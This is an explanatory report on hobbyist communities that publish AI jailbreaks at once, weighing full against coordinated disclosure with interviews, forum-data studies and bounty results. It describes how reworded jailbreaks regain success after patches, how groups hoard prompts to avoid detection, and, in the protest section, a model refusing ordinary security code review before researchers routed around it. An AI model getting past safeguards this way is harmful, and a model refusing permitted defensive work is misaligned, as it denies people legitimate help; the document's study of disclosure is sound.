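# Immediate Publication of AI Jailbreaks by Public Communities

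## What jailbreaks are and how flaws get disclosed

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. Those safeguards include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, filters, and monitoring of accounts for misuse. One common filter is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it first meant removing the restrictions on devices, particularly Apple's, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima.

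Hobbyists have looked for jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many of them post what they find on X, Reddit, Discord or GitHub as soon as it works, without telling the developer first. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and VentureBeat (2024) reported that a working jailbreak was public on X by 2:29 p.m. People in software security have argued about this kind of publication for more than thirty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from them, though it only partly fits jailbreaks.

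### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

An ordinary software vulnerability is in a specific place in the code. For example, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, an attacker can use an overlong one to overwrite memory. Another programmer can then correct that line and ship a patch that closes the hole on every machine that installs it. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that training has spread across the model's parameters, and fixing it may mean retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. They prefer the broader term "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design.

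A jailbreak's success is also a matter of rate, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and the same prompt can fail once and work a minute later. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 20 responses to every prompt from every model they tested and recorded the share that were not refusals. If a developer cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 10%, somebody who tries twenty times still has about an 88% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The change slows the attack and gives the developer's monitoring more attempts to detect, but it doesn't remove the flaw as a software patch normally would.

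Small changes of wording can also undo a repair. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested jailbreaks from public forums against the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. By then, about 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective ones, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. That model is long out of date, and newer safeguards may hold up better. But in 2024 the best-known jailbreaker claimed to VentureBeat that nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, and that a few retries or changed words would get it working again.

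Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Most consumer models run on the developer's own servers, where users cannot see which version they have, and Cattell and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce the original problem after a repair. An advantage of hosting over ordinary software is that the developer can change the model for everyone at once. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

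A jailbreak may also work on models from other companies. Chang and colleagues tested how far this goes with 150 small research models, all given the same kind of safety training. They compared which prompts broke which models, correcting for chance variation in the samples:

| What the two models shared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different random order in the safety training | 0.984 |
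| The same pretraining data, in separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Many of the same jailbreaks work on different models. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 8% less often on a model pretrained separately on different data. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for two models pretrained separately on the same data in only 27% of pairs. So a published jailbreak probably works to some extent on other models, but finding the strongest attack on each model takes a new search. Commercial rivals also differ in size and safety training, which this experiment mostly held fixed, so the figures may not apply to them.

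A universal jailbreak works across a wide variety of forbidden requests, though members of the jailbreaking communities often use the term for a jailbreak that works across many models. Some current systems still have universal jailbreaks in the first sense. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports numerous ones in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the same search methods.

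### Four ways to handle a discovered jailbreak

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the oldest coordinator of software vulnerability reports. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists five philosophies of disclosure, ranging from no disclosure to full disclosure. The courses of action that matter most for jailbreaks are full disclosure, coordinated disclosure, hoarding and permanent silence.

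In an invented case, a hobbyist named Mara finds a wording on 1 March that gets developer A's chatbot to write convincing fraud letters about six times in ten. The same wording works on rival developer B's model about two times in ten.

Full disclosure means publishing working details of a flaw immediately, without waiting for the vendor to fix it. Mara posts the wording on X that evening. A, B, A's customers, other hobbyists and any fraudster who follows her account can all learn it within the hour, so B has as much warning as A. A starts work on a fix on 2 March, and anyone can paste in the wording until A finishes. When A announces the fix, strangers can try small variations of the wording and post whether the fix holds.

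Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or an agreed period. Mara emails A on 1 March, and they agree to a 45-day embargo, during which the flaw stays secret. A reproduces the jailbreak, retrains its classifier and asks Mara to try again. On 15 April they publish together, probably describing the weakness but leaving out the jailbreak's wording, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. Customers learn of the flaw only then, six weeks after Mara's report, and so does B unless someone told it earlier. If Mara and A cannot agree on a date, she can still post everything.

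The embargo can fail in the meantime. A fraudster may independently find the same wording on 20 March, which is called rediscovery, and the secrecy then leaves customers unaware of the flaw while he uses it. Someone who knows about the flaw may also leak it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), joint guidance from American, British, Dutch and Japanese security agencies, warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. The risk of leaks can be hard to avoid with jailbreaks, because several developers may need to know about them.

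Mara's choice will depend partly on A's terms. A may run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws under conditions A sets. It may offer safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. It may also ask for a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids participants from revealing findings without A's consent.

If Mara signs an NDA with no end date and A never consents to publication, the result is permanent silence. A learns of the jailbreak on 1 March and may or may not repair it, but its customers never hear about it, and B's model stays vulnerable to the same wording. If Mara instead deletes her notes and tells no one, even A does not know. CISA and its partners advise suppliers against blanket NDAs and against fixing flaws without disclosing them. Some hackers, however, have defended silence. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability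 Disclosure* describes a movement, Anti.security.is, that wanted to end all publication of undisclosed vulnerabilities and exploits (working attack code) so that unskilled attackers could not pick them up.

Hoarding is keeping a working jailbreak within a private group so that the developer does not learn of it and block it. Here Mara shares the wording with a dozen friends in a closed Discord channel on 1 March, and they use it all summer. A may find out in August, when its monitoring flags one of the accounts, but customers and B may never find out. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, relays a comment that people also traded software vulnerabilities in secret for a long time before CERT existed.

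The stakes in all four versions depend on the capability gain, which is what the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other models and tools already allow. If an open-weight model writes fraud letters just as well, Mara's post barely helps the fraudster, so her embargo would have protected very little.

### How software arrived at the deadline

In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm severely disrupted much of the young internet. According to FIRST, a federation of incident response teams, in a history of its own origins, people responded in isolation and without coordination, duplicating work and issuing conflicting solutions. The team that became CERT/CC dates from 14 November of that year, according to Communications of the ACM. People who found flaws could now report them to this team, though some of what it learned never reached the public.

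That discretion annoyed people. In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could post a vulnerability and discuss remedies. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* calls Bugtraq a major node of the full-disclosure movement, which it credits with creating public pressure on vendors to fix their products. A vendor loses little by leaving a flaw unfixed while no one else knows about it, but has to act once customers and attackers have read about it. In ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, Elias Levy of the security site SecurityFocus.com said that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one within ten years. He called exploits the most contentious part of it, but defended publishing them because they are often the best way to explain a problem.

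CERT/CC partly adopted the movement's position in October 2000. Under its new policy, CERT/CC (2000) would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It would not distribute exploits because, in its experience, their malicious use harmed far more people than their availability helped. But it accepted the movement's complaint about vendors. Without responsible disclosure, it wrote, finders "often feel they have no choice" but to go public to force a repair. The deadline kept pressure on vendors while giving them time to work on a repair before publication. CERT/CC would shorten it if there was evidence that attackers were already using a flaw, and extend it if the repair required changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system. A jailbreak that only retraining can fix seems closer to the cases that warranted an extension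 than to an ordinary bug.

Route Fifty (2000) observed at the time that the compromise left the dispute over full disclosure unresolved, because many IT professionals seldom trusted vendors to fix holes voluntarily. Coordinated disclosure has nonetheless become standard practice, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act now requires suppliers operating there to maintain a disclosure policy. AI companies have been slower to adopt it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no disclosure channel, and it leaves open whether AI flaws need their own rules.

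### The people who find and publish jailbreaks

The best-known early jailbreaks were the "DAN" prompts, short for "Do Anything Now", which asked ChatGPT to play a character free of its rules. Reddit users shared them and rewrote them as OpenAI blocked them. A Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months, according to a 2023 count cited by Shen and colleagues. They also found active collections on six Discord servers and on prompt-sharing websites, one of which let visitors vote on how well each jailbreak worked. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit had banned the forum in December 2025 and that X's terms of service would explicitly forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

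The best-known figure in jailbreaking, who goes by Pliny the Liberator or Pliny the Prompter and has kept his real name out of the press, created the GPT-4o jailbreak of May 2024. He started the Discord server BASI with a handful of friends from Twitter who set one another hacking games. It is unclear when the server began. VentureBeat dates it to May 2023, but in the same article Pliny says he started jailbreaking about nine months before the interview, which would be late summer 2023. He also publishes collections of prompt templates for anyone to use, and leads BT6, a smaller collective that vets its members for skill and integrity. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast with Pliny and his collaborator John V, the group takes on work only if it can release the data openly. BASI is far from the only such group. To Vima reported in May 2026 that David McCarthy, a 34-year-old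 in San José, California, runs one with nearly 9,000 members.

Three other groups use the same methods as these hobbyists and sometimes include the same people. Academic red teams attack models to study and improve them, and commonly report what they find. Shen and colleagues notified OpenAI and four other organisations, one of which had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted their paper. Contestants attack models for prizes, under the organiser's rules. HackAPrompt, a competition partly funded by AI companies, drew 30,000 entrants within a year. Criminals attack models to use the output or to get something they can sell. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of the threat-intelligence firm Open Measures says that people discover techniques on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, promote them on X and sell them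 on Telegram.

One person can belong to several of these groups. Pliny did paid red-team work in 2024 while posting jailbreaks for free, and Valen Tagliabue, who won HackAPrompt, spent much of 2025 probing Claude models with Anthropic. The line between jailbreaking and crime is also unclear, because breaking a model's usage policy can be legal. A developer that sees a new jailbreak on X often cannot tell which kind of person wrote it, or which kinds have already copied it.

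## Why jailbreakers say they publish at once

Jailbreakers have explained themselves in research interviews, podcasts, newsletters and posts. They often say that they enjoy the work, are curious and like the attention. They also argue that publishing at once is right. Those arguments need to be judged separately from the motives, because someone who posts a jailbreak purely for attention may still benefit the public.

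### What 28 early jailbreakers told researchers

The most detailed evidence on motives dates from the weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports on 28 in-depth interviews, held in December 2022 and January 2023, with people who deliberately provoked language models into misbehaving. The researchers first contacted the people most active in online discussion of jailbreaking, then asked each one to suggest others. The participants included academics, students, Microsoft and Google employees, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. From almost 27 hours of video, the researchers tagged more than 2,000 passages and grouped the tags into themes. This method, called grounded theory, builds an explanation from what people say instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

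Most participants (defined as more than 14 of the 28) attacked models simply for fun, and curiosity drove much of the activity. Many (defined as 7 to 13) also worried about what would happen if nobody attacked these models in the open. One did not want Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, or anyone else to believe that Altman had powerful AI under control. Many mentioned social credit, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a harmless joke prompt. Some already worked on professional red teams, and one said he hoped to be hired to do this.

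For at least one participant, publishing was part of the fun. He had performed improvised comedy, and he described posting, watching the response and answering people as a single form of play. A private report to a developer would have removed most of that. The participants also depended on one another's posts. One estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, borrowing and altering each other's ideas. Even professional red teamers relied on Twitter to build up their tools. Only one participant recalled being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, by somebody who wished he hadn't written about them.

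The researchers used "responsible disclosure" as one of their 265 tags, but they never discuss it in the published findings. The interviews are therefore a much better source on why people attack models than on why they tell the public before they tell the developer.

The sample has other limits. The researchers looked for people who posted openly, so they cannot compare this group with people who hoard jailbreaks or report them privately. Inie told PsyPost that people were sharing failures in closed Discord channels as well as on public social media. The researchers describe the activity as non-malicious, but their definition of red teaming already excluded malicious activity, and they acknowledge that participants would be unlikely to confess to crimes. The group was also overwhelmingly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview.

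The interviews are also nearly four years old. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports much more recent interviews with 22 people, but they were practitioners who design and evaluate test datasets. The evidence for hobbyists' reasons since 2023 is mostly public statements by a few prominent people, who naturally want to look good.

### Fun, defiance and attention

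Jailbreakers have also said in interviews that they do it for fun. A Reddit jailbreaker told Inverse that it was an entertaining way to spend his downtime, and a 16-year-old in India called it a pastime. Pliny was more combative, telling VentureBeat in 2024 that he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something and that each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's researchers and resources.

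Publishing a jailbreak can attract substantial attention. Alex Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student and a prolific writer of jailbreaks when Fortune (2023) profiled him. One of his posts about GPT-4 in March 2023 drew over 1.4 million views, and his newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers in a week. He later became head of developer relations at Anthropic, according to his own author page. It's unclear how much the jailbreaks helped him get the job, but having published them evidently didn't disqualify him.

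Jailbreakers also have a reputational reason to publish at once. The first person to break a new model gets most of the attention, and would lose much of it by waiting out a six-week embargo. This motive makes their arguments for speed harder to take at face value, though it does not refute them.

### Publicity forces fixes

Pliny told VentureBeat that most AI organisations probably recognise public disclosure of jailbreaks as a public service, because it helps them do their job. He also said that red teaming offers the best chance of finding and patching harmful flaws before they get out of hand. This justifies immediate publication only if the developer can fix the flaw and would do so more slowly after a private report, and if the fix prevents more harm than the published attack causes in the meantime.

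Some evidence suggests that developers respond to published jailbreaks. In an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*, Albert said he knew that OpenAI looked at his collection of jailbreaks and used some for further training. Inie and colleagues say that many of their participants' techniques stopped working partly because the community was so open.

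But Albert also told VentureBeat in 2023 that developers usually did not patch jailbreaks very quickly. Pliny boasted that nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, which weakens his own argument. If changing a few words restores a jailbreak, attackers can keep using a published one after developers patch it. Pliny also called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors", so it is odd to defend publication as a way of repairing them.

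He could answer that the pressure works on the company as a whole, because a developer that expects embarrassment at every launch will spend more on its next model's safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards have improved. 0DIN (2026), a private bounty programme for AI flaws, found 130 working jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.7, 91 in Opus 4.8 and at least 11 in Fable 5, which it lost access to before it had finished. But Anthropic was also running closed bounties, so nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from public embarrassment.

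Albert also published his jailbreaks because he wanted others to build on them. This is a better argument for including the working details, since people can't build on an attack they haven't seen. In *Report #5* of his newsletter, Albert (2023) argued that 1,000 people writing jailbreaks would discover many more new methods than ten researchers in a lab, and that it was better to find these weaknesses now than five years later in a more powerful model. His argument assumes that lessons from a weak model carry over to a strong one, and that defenders learn more from the shared work than attackers do.

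A 45-day deadline like CERT/CC's would put much of the same pressure on the developer, and other people could start building on the jailbreak on day 46. Anyone who defends immediate publication on these grounds has to explain why the developer would waste those weeks.

### Attackers would find it anyway

When some readers asked Albert why he hadn't gone to OpenAI first, he replied that the company already knew about many of these weaknesses. He also said on the podcast that none of his jailbreaks took much time, and that it was funny that one person could do this after OpenAI had spent six months preparing the model. If a student can break a model in a few hours, a fraudster presumably can too, so publishing the jailbreak gives the fraudster little new information.

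This argument holds only if attackers are about as good at jailbreaking as the hobbyists and search about as hard. Albert's case for crowds suggests otherwise. If a thousand people find far more jailbreaks than ten experts do, a criminal working alone will miss most of what the thousand find, unless they post it where he can read it. Publication also helps people who could never have found a jailbreak themselves but can copy and paste one.

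How much publication helps attackers depends on how hard the jailbreak was to find. According to the Greek outlet LiFO, Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says a few minutes of clever wording can be enough to get less serious material, while getting really dangerous material out of the most advanced models may take days of specialised work. The argument for publishing at once is fairly convincing for jailbreaks that take minutes. When a jailbreak takes days, publishing it saves an attacker work that he might not have been able to do. That objection would be weaker if people often found the same jailbreaks independently, but neither Albert nor Pliny gives figures on how often this happens.

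Pliny and John V give a different version, according to Latent Space's notes to its December 2025 interview. They consider it futile to lock down a company's model when open-source models are right behind it. On this view, an attacker doesn't need the same jailbreak, because he can soon get the same answers from a model with no safeguards to break. But a jailbreak posted within hours of a launch comes out when the new model's lead over open-weight models is greatest. This reasoning therefore supports waiting a few months better than it supports posting at once.

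### Safeguards give false assurance

Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed thought the public was too trusting. One wanted to tell developers who build products on language models about an attack that had no known fix, because he thought there were some applications they should not build until somebody found one. A company that believes its chatbot is safe may connect it to customer records, and a public demonstration of an attack might stop the company from doing so.

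In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) described Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" of a more powerful Anthropic model, with guardrails against its use in cyberattacks. He noted that someone had bypassed these guardrails within days.

Pliny posted screenshots that he said showed useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, among other things. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but readers usually can't tell from screenshots of chemistry whether the information would help anyone make a weapon. People who had too much confidence in the model's safety may therefore become more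 alarmed than the evidence justifies.

0DIN's count is better evidence because it compares several models. Eleven working jailbreaks show that Fable 5's safeguards could fail, but the fall from 130 suggests that they still had some effect. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that guardrails are "security theater", which Latent Space's notes attribute to Pliny and John V. In early 2023, a professional red teamer told Inie and colleagues that he couldn't think of a time his team had failed to make a model misbehave. Someone testing the best-defended models today would probably have some failures to report.

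If a developer overstates its safeguards, customers need to know that the safeguards fail, roughly how often, and on what kinds of requests, but they rarely need the text of the jailbreak.

### Information should be free

Pliny told VentureBeat that "transparency and freedom of information" were reasons to remove what he called the chains on AI models. He also thought removing them would make a conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He said jailbreaks unlock useful things, including humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis.

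The principle that all information should be free would cover instructions for nerve agents, and some jailbreakers clearly don't go that far. Albert said he was fine with blocks on help with killing people or making illegal drugs, but wanted users to have more control over nearly everything else. He also thought that anyone who found a flaw exposing ChatGPT users' private information should report it to OpenAI confidentially. These exceptions raise the question of which information should be free, and a universal jailbreak is poorly suited to answering it because it unlocks song lyrics and weapon instructions together.

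Jailbreakers also apply the principle to their own findings. According to Latent Space's notes, Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty, and one point of contention was his demand that the resulting data be open. The case for this is stronger, because if a developer keeps all the successful attacks, outsiders can't check its claims about its safeguards and researchers can't study the attacks. Published jailbreaks reach people who work on defence. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that seeing jailbreaks "in the wild" helped motivate practitioners to build test datasets. They also list community red teaming among the sources of BeaverTails, a widely used set of about 30,000 questions and answers.

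None of those uses depends on same-day release. A dataset built from jailbreaks published after a repair would serve researchers nearly as well, although it would be less useful for checking whether the repair worked. The principle rules out only permanent secrecy, which coordinated disclosure also rules out.

### Publishing as protest

Some jailbreakers object to the rules themselves. Albert told The Cognitive Revolution that he meant his jailbreaks partly as pushback against OpenAI's fine-tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse some of them. He thought it gave the model a robotic tone and narrowed its range. It also made the model reluctant to give advice that people would otherwise have to pay a doctor or lawyer for.

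His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, had tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI and was less sure. He had seen nothing to suggest that the released version was much worse. When a chatbot hesitated over a medical question, he could sometimes get its help by earnestly explaining what he needed, without a full jailbreak.

By 2026 security professionals were making a similar complaint, with more at stake. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relayed an account by Kate Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, of researchers testing Fable 5 on code with known or deliberately planted security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers then asked it to fix the code and, through a manual process of several steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris and Willison found it absurd to treat this as a dangerous jailbreak,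 since fixing security flaws is among the most important things a coding model can do. If they are right, the safeguard hindered defenders doing ordinary work.

Even if models do refuse too much, it doesn't follow that anyone should post a working attack. Anyone can show the problem without a jailbreak by publishing the reasonable requests a model refused. A protester who wants to show that a rule can't be enforced does have to break it, but can announce the jailbreak and show a harmless result without publishing the prompt. Albert's third reason for publishing was that jailbreaks are flashy and bring outsiders into the debate about AI, but a funny or alarming answer does that better than the long prompt that produced it.

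Posting the attack itself lets other people verify that it works. Anthropic's response to Pliny's screenshots shows how easily a developer can dispute a claim when the method is secret. An independent tester could reproduce the jailbreak and confirm that it works, but the protester and the public would have to trust the tester. If no such tester exists and a developer denies a true claim, the protester has a real case for releasing more.

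The second reason is that publishing lets other people use the model without the rule. Someone who believes that a chatbot should answer medical questions may want those answers available today. Whether this is reasonable depends on what else the jailbreak unlocks. Albert said he would post a jailbreak only if it had first answered the worst questions he could think of, including how to make a weapon. He then showed the public a milder example. He withheld the dangerous answers, but readers could use the jailbreak to get them, because it removed the limits he supported as well as the ones he objected to.

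The protest argument would support publishing a jailbreak that unlocked nothing worse than medical advice, but for a universal jailbreak, it supports only announcing that the jailbreak exists. Even Pliny withheld a jailbreak in July 2026.

### No acceptable private channel

In March 2023 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models, and that he was considering a bounty programme. The programme launched a few weeks later, with jailbreaks listed first among its exclusions. Albert asked whether it was all lip service. His collaborator Vaibhav Kumar, who had supplied the idea for one of the GPT-4 jailbreaks, had tried to contact OpenAI about it weeks before Albert posted it.

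Pliny complained about a channel that did exist. Latent Space's notes on Anthropic's challenge mention interface bugs, judging failures and changing criteria for success, though this is the jailbreakers' account. According to the notes, the pair also turned down work for large companies.

These are good reasons to refuse a company's bounty or NDA, but weaker reasons to publish without warning it. A finder who dislikes the terms can still email the developer, without needing anyone's consent, to describe the jailbreak and say that it will be public in two weeks. If the developer ignores the email, the finder will have waited two weeks but will have a much better justification for publishing.

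A jailbreaker may have many developers to notify. Albert originally planned to sort his collection by model, but found that the jailbreaks worked on all the models with slight changes. A hobbyist who wanted to be fair to every developer might have to contact half a dozen companies, some of which have no disclosure channel. That is a lot to ask of a 16-year-old, and this practical difficulty is a better defence of immediate publication than most arguments from principle.

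### Jailbreakers and critics who disagree

Valen Tagliabue, the HackAPrompt winner, reports his successful jailbreaks privately and securely to the company that made the model so that it can fix the vulnerability, according to LiFO, which draws on an interview he gave to the Guardian. He told the newspaper that he does this mainly to make these systems safer, not for the money. The day after one success, he found himself crying on his terrace, having spent hours manipulating something that answered him. He also told the Guardian that he had seen other jailbreakers push themselves past their limits and break down, as To Vima also reports.

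Tagliabue's example shows that a first-rate jailbreaker can work without publishing attacks. But he has worked with AI laboratories and presumably knows whom to contact, while an anonymous Reddit user who reports an attack may get no reply.

David McCarthy, who runs a large jailbreaking group on Discord, describes himself as someone who wants to learn the rules in order to bend them. He told the Guardian that jailbreaking was a constant obsession that he loved. According to LiFO, he accepts that some people may use the techniques for something really dangerous, but his members keep sharing them. His server fits neither full disclosure nor hoarding very well, because developers won't necessarily see what people post there, but it has so many members that nobody can be confident criminals won't see it.

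Other critics think public jailbreaks matter less than either side supposes. In *Jailbreaking*, written for the security company Blue41, Tim Van hamme says that AI companies don't care about jailbreaking and that he can't entirely disagree with them. He says researchers take pride in getting past restrictions and enjoy the media coverage. If companies really don't care, publicity can't be forcing many fixes. But his claim looks too sweeping, since Anthropic runs bounties for jailbreaks and Albert says OpenAI trained on his.

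0DIN makes a narrower criticism, that systematic testing against a catalogue of known attacks reveals more than "headline grabbing single exploits" do. It promotes a scanner for that kind of testing, so it has an interest in the comparison. Still, a single post on X can show only that one attack worked on one model at least once, and showing that Fable 5 was much harder to break than the models before it required a catalogue.

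## What data from forums and chat servers show

Researchers have collected posts in bulk to measure how far jailbreaks spread and how often they work, neither of which jailbreakers' own statements can show. Three studies did this in detail, two with posts from 2023 and one with posts from early 2025. All three relied mainly on places open to outsiders, so they cover people who publish jailbreaks much better than people who keep them to themselves.

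### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, using three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The prompts included 1,405 jailbreaks, most of which users had marked with a tag or keyword. The researchers looked for standard formats for sharing prompts, such as tables, so they probably missed jailbreaks pasted into ordinary conversation. They also did not collect directly from X.

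The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these shared only one. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that amateurs do most of the sharing. But sharing a single jailbreak doesn't show that someone is an amateur, because most people who post on a large forum do so only once. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, with a median of one post each.

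Twenty-eight accounts were much more persistent, working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and sharing about nine each. If those prompts don't overlap, 3.5% of the accounts supplied roughly 18% of the jailbreaks, so a developer could have learned a lot by following a few dozen people. The busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

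Shen and colleagues also grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 groups. They call these "communities", but "families" is clearer because the groups consist of prompts. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days. The larger families lasted 208 days on average, and 24 accounts spread them across seven sources. These durations run from the first recorded post to the last, and people can keep sharing a jailbreak after it stops working.

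To measure whether the jailbreaks worked, the researchers put forbidden questions to three versions of GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT. They recorded how often the model answered:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Jailbreaks from the 11 largest families | Jailbreaks from smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

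The model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak because the list included legal advice, financial advice and political lobbying. Jailbreaks from the largest families made much more difference on questions about illegal activity, where they raised the March version's answer rate from 5% to 52%.

Jailbreaks worked almost as well on the June version of OpenAI's model as on the March version. By November, the model was more likely to answer a forbidden question without a jailbreak than with one. It even refused to add one and one when the request included a jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had introduced an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak attempts.

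The less popular jailbreaks, those from small families, had done slightly worse than the popular ones before November but did slightly better that month. The best of them still worked 87% of the time, compared with 48% for the best from the large families. This would be expected if OpenAI had concentrated on the most visible jailbreaks. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers tested 129 jailbreaks from small families and only 55 from large ones, so the small families had more chances to produce one that still worked unusually well.

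Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. They generally reached prompt-sharing websites last, on average 23 days after the first post elsewhere. A developer that watched the forums therefore had about half as long as CERT/CC's 45-day embargo before a jailbreak reached websites built for finding and copying prompts. Anyone reading the forums could use the jailbreak in the meantime.

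Even this short warning may have been disappearing by the end of the study. From September 2023, more than three-quarters of the jailbreaks appeared on websites, and two of the newest large families appeared only on one site, FlowGPT. Users had begun to combine a jailbreak and a model into ready-made services, and promoted these on the forums.

### Members who asked others not to share

One family, which Shen and colleagues call "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It first appeared on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach the websites, nearly five times the average, and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the Discord comments, the researchers found members explicitly asking others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

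The family reached the websites around 21 July and Reddit around 23 August, counting from its first recorded post. Its last recorded post was on 9 September, so it stayed on Discord for about two-thirds of its recorded life. This hoarding happened in the same months and on the same platform as full disclosure.

The secrecy was fairly weak. Shen and colleagues found their Discord servers through a public directory, and OpenAI's staff could have done the same. They say only that the delay "may be intentional". One family is enough to show that some people hoard jailbreaks, but not to estimate how many do. A group that kept its jailbreaks completely secret would not appear in the data.

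The members' request is still useful evidence about publication. They tried to keep the jailbreak off Reddit because they wanted it to keep working. They evidently believed that a public post would help the developer block it, as Pliny and Albert also claim. Hoarders' opinion is more convincing on this point because they have no reason to flatter people who publish.

### Votes as a sign that a jailbreak works

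Albert collected jailbreaks on a website called JailbreakChat, where logged-in visitors voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it failed. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used these votes in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* to estimate when each jailbreak was popular. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site, dated between 26 February and 27 December 2023. They kept 76 universal jailbreaks, leaving out those that needed several rounds of conversation.

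Visitors could change their votes at any time, so a jailbreak's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) should fall if it stopped working. Piet and colleagues treated the day each prompt "went viral" as its first day and discarded earlier votes. They assumed that net votes changed at a constant rate between archived copies.

They then simulated which jailbreaks people would use. Novices choose a prompt with probability proportional to its net votes, because popular prompts are easy to find. Experienced users choose with probability proportional to how fast a prompt's votes are rising, and ignore prompts that are losing votes. The simulation makes ten choices a day, and each is equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user.

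In an invented example, a prompt jumps to 200 net votes on 10 March, its largest daily gain and its highest total. The next two archived copies show 150 votes on 20 March and 170 on 30 March. All prompts with positive votes have 1,000 between them on both days below, and on 25 March the rising prompts are together gaining 20 votes a day.

| | 15 March | 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Net votes | 175 | 160 |
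| Change per day | −5 | +2 |
| Chance that a novice picks it | 17.5% | 16% |
| Chance that an experienced user picks it | 0% | 10% |
| Expected uses in ten draws | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The prompt has fewer votes on 25 March but gets more simulated use, because experienced users have noticed its recovery.

The example also shows a weakness in the method. Votes are a poor guide to the day a jailbreak stopped working, because they measure its reputation, which can last well after it has failed. Suppose the developer had blocked this prompt completely on 10 March, and it kept losing five votes a day. It would take 40 days to reach zero, and the simulated novices would keep choosing it until then.

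In the real votes, different jailbreaks were the favourite at different times during 2023, and the mixture changed gradually. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, so some of the later changes may reflect votes on old prompts. The gradual change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that developers were slow to block jailbreaks.

### What a detector gained from retraining

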